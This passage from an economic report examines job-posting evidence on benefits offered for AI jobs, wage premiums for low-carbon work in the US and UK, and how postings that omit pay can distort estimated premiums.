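Employers can also compete for workers with benefits, which pay figures don't include. Castaneda and colleagues found that US AI postings were more likely than comparable postings to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. They found little sign of a similar difference for paid leave or tuition help. The difference in remote work shrank noticeably when they held occupation constant, presumably because many computing jobs suit remote work whether or not they involve AI.

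A sentence about inclusive culture costs an employer almost nothing to add to a posting, so it is weak evidence of demand. An offer of remote work is better evidence because workers value it highly. Castaneda and colleagues cite research finding that US technology workers would accept 25% less pay on average for a remote or hybrid job. Since 2022, the AI pay premium has been smaller in postings that offer remote work, so some employers may be offering flexibility instead of higher pay.

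The extra benefits were clearest at small, medium-sized and large firms. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of leading US companies, AI postings stood out only for their wording about inclusive culture. These companies may offer the same benefits to all staff and so see no need to list them in each posting.

### Pay for green skills

The wage premium for low-carbon work in the United States is small and fell during the 2010s. Within the same occupation and local area, low-carbon postings offered 7.9% higher pay than other postings in 2010 to 2012 and 4.5% higher pay in 2017 to 2019. When Saussay and colleagues also limited the comparison to postings from the same employer, the premium was 5.2% in the first period and 3.0% in the second.

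Holding the employer constant matters because firms that pay well also tend to post more low-carbon jobs. Suppose an electricity company pays all its staff 10% more than other firms and advertises many solar jobs. A comparison across firms would attribute the extra pay to solar work. Comparing the company's solar jobs with its other jobs avoids this mistake.

For engineers and scientists, the low-carbon premium had turned negative by 2017 to 2019. This fits the falling share of low-carbon jobs among engineering postings. Saussay and colleagues also suggest that the premium fell because stimulus subsidies ended or because more people had trained for the work.

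In construction and extraction, fossil-fuel jobs offered about 17% more pay than other jobs, while low-carbon jobs offered no premium. Much of the fossil-fuel premium disappeared in comparisons of jobs at the same employer, which suggests that it came from working for high-paying companies. An oil worker who moved to a solar installer could lose that premium even if the new job needed as much skill.

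In the UK, the green share of job postings grew by 67% in five years, but the pay premium for green jobs was only 3%. Demand could still have grown strongly if enough workers were able to move into green jobs. But unlike for AI in the United States, pay provides little independent evidence that the growth in postings reflects stronger demand.

### Missing pay

Most job postings do not state pay. In the UK data, 39% of all postings did, but only 31% of AI postings. The main pay equation used 899,160 of the roughly 11 million postings, or about 8%, presumably because many others also lacked details such as experience. About 36% of US postings stated pay in the data that Castaneda and colleagues used, and 21% did in the older data that Saussay and colleagues used.

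If the best-paying employers leave pay out of their advertisements, the pay premium for AI jobs will look too small. Suppose five AI jobs pay £70,000 and five pay £50,000, while other jobs pay £45,000 on average. The true AI premium is 33%. If advertisements state the pay for only one of the £70,000 jobs and four of the £50,000 jobs, the advertised average is £54,000 and the premium appears to be 20%. If the lower-paying employers were the ones leaving out pay, the premium would look too large.

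Changes in which postings state pay can also distort the trend. Between the two periods Saussay and colleagues compared, the number of postings with usable pay data more than tripled, and average advertised pay fell from about $66,000 to $59,000 in 2019 dollars. The mix of jobs that stated pay had evidently changed, which may explain part of the fall in the low-carbon premium.

Advertised pay also differs from what people receive. Applicants negotiate, and advertisements may leave out bonuses or company shares, which can be a large part of an AI engineer's income. Saussay and colleagues cite research showing that advertised pay in Lightcast's data closely tracks official US wage figures. This supports comparisons between occupations, but the official figures do not identify AI or low-carbon jobs within an occupation, so they cannot confirm whether either kind of job pays more.
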